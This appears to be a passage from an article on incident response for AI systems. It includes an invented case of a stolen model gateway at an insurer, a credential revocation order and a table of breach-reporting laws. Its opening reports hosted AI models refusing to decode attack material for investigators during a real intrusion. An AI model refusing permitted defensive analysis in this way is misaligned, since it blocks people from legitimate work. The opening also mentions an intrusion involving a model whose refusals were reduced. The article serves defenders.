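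The security vendor Zenity argues in *Refused at the Worst Moment* that the refusals slowed the defenders but not the attacker. A provider that had checked an investigator's identity beforehand would not have to judge a request by its text alone, and could allow that person to decode malicious programs.

But criminals already trade in stolen AI accounts, and an account with fewer refusals would be worth more to them. The July intrusion also shows what capable models can do when a developer reduces their refusals, as OpenAI had done for its test. A provider could permit analysis and still have its model refuse to write new attacks, though a full explanation of an exploit may be most of what someone needs to build one.

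Advance enrolment, limited to decoding and explaining evidence from the investigator's own network, seems worth trying because a company under attack has no time to prove who it is. The benefit is hard to estimate, since Hugging Face has not said how many hours it lost to the refusals. The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to test a model on their own machines before they need it, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will accept real attack material.

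Marlpit can't run GLM-5.2. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 377 gigabytes, more than six times as much as Marlpit's own model. The team chose a smaller open-weight model and tested it on 40 scrambled scripts from old security exercises. It decoded 31 correctly, so it can suggest where an analyst should look but can't show that nothing else was stolen.

### The order of work

1. **Preserve evidence.** Leave the machine running to keep its memory intact. Stop any software that automatically replaces faulty machines, and copy the memory and disk.
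2. **Isolate.** Cut the machine's network connections, except one for investigators. This doesn't erase the memory, so it can happen before the copying finishes.
3. **Revoke credentials in order of reach.** Rank them by possible harm, as in the inventory, and count any other credentials that each one gives access to.
4. **Rebuild from verified copies.** Use signed software and reviewed settings. A backup made after the break-in may contain the intruder's changes.
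5. **Check models and datasets.** Verify the signature on each model and the hash of each frozen dataset. If the intruder could have used the signing key, compare the files with hashes kept somewhere else.
6. **Decide when service is safe.** Someone who didn't do the repair should make this decision, using conditions agreed beforehand.

The order within step 3 matters because some credentials can create or fetch others. If a company replaces a provider key while the intruder can still read the secrets store, the intruder can take the new key too. The company can therefore revoke the old key first and wait to issue its replacement until the rebuilt system is ready.

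Investigators disagree about how much effort to put into a timeline of a breach. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute told The Stack that Hugging Face's logs contained invented material and test code that looked like malware. He advises rebuilding from clean copies instead of reconstructing "a half-fake timeline". Elastic lists signs that help sort such logs, including commands repeated after they had succeeded.

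The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends building a timeline with AI assistance and replacing credentials en masse. Marlpit rebuilds without waiting for a timeline, but still needs one to find out whose data the intruder saw.

### A stolen gateway at Marlpit

In this invented example, the plan was first used in a real breach at 2:10 on a Saturday morning. A malicious extension in an engineer's code editor had stolen her login session. Because she was one of the gateway's two administrators, the intruder was able to start a shell on the gateway through its function for adding MCP servers. Two minutes after the shell read the gateway's settings, the automatic rule cut the gateway off. The analyst on duty opened the alert at 2:16.

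The gateway was still running, so she started copying its memory and disk. She then disconnected the engineer's laptop, ended the stolen session and began revoking all 19 credentials.

| Order | Credential | Reason for its place | Revoked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway's cloud identity | It can read provider keys in the secrets store | 2:24 |
| 2 | The provider key that works from any network | A thief can spend money with it from anywhere | 2:27 |
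| 3 | The master key | It also controls the standby gateway and can create virtual keys | 2:31 |
| 4 | The other provider key | It works only from Marlpit's own addresses | 2:34 |
| 5 | The database password | It works only inside Marlpit's network | 2:40 |
| 6 | 14 virtual keys | Each has a spending limit and a short list of models | 2:52 |

A manager wanted to restore service at once by switching to the standby gateway. The analyst refused because the standby accepted the same stolen master key. Claims staff searched for documents by hand over the weekend.

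The team rebuilt the gateway from its signed container image and restored the database from Friday evening's backup, made before the intruder's first login. An engineer then tried every old credential. The 14 virtual keys worked again because the backup was made before the analyst revoked them. The engineer deleted them and issued new ones.

The model's signature and the hash of the 40,000 claims were both correct. The document index changes daily, so no single hash covers it. A program compared each document with the original in the claims system and found no differences. The daily comparison with the provider's bill showed nine requests that hadn't come through the gateway, all made before 2:27.

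Marlpit had agreed on four conditions for restarting. The team had to find and close the intruder's way in, every old credential had to fail, the files had to match their verified copies, and a test shell on the new gateway had to set off the alarm. The head of claims systems approved the restart at 4 p.m. on Sunday, nearly 38 hours after the break-in. For the next month, any attempt to use an old credential would alert the analyst on duty.

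The gateway's memory had held 63 recent prompts, 19 of which contained a customer's medical details. No log records what a program reads from memory, so Marlpit had to assume that the intruder had seen all 63.

### Whom the law requires a company to tell

The table gives the main deadlines as they stood in late 2026.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | The data protection authority, unless harm to people is unlikely; the people affected, if the risk to them is high | 72 hours after becoming aware; people without undue delay |
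| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Most insurers, banks and other financial firms | The financial supervisor | For a major incident, 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | The national incident response team and the EU agency ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report |
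| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in immediate danger |
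| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The state | 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A company that only uses the product has no duty to report under this law, but it should tell the manufacturer, who may not know about the attack.

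An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure, so a stolen password alone does not qualify. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents.

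California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could therefore have its most valuable model stolen and not have to report it to the state under that provision.

Marlpit is an EU insurer, so two of these laws applied to its break-in. It classified the incident as major because claims handling depends on the assistant, and reported it to its financial supervisor on Saturday morning. Its data protection officer counted the GDPR's 72 hours from 2:16 on Saturday, when the analyst opened the alert, so her deadline was 2:16 on Tuesday. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this limit to 96 hours, but companies should plan for 72 until such a change takes effect.

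The officer reported on Sunday, before the investigation was complete, because the GDPR lets a company supply details in stages. Similarly, Hugging Face had said in its first public notice that it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, and it later corrected several details.

Marlpit wrote to the 19 customers on Monday because medical details in a stranger's hands are a high risk. The letters said plainly that the company didn't know whether the intruder had read the details. The Cyber Resilience Act required nothing, since Marlpit sells no software. The AI Act required nothing either, because the assistant only looks up documents and claims and the break-in caused none of the harms the Act lists. The team also reported the malicious extension to the company that runs the editor's marketplace, which removed it the same day, after 340 other people had installed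 it.
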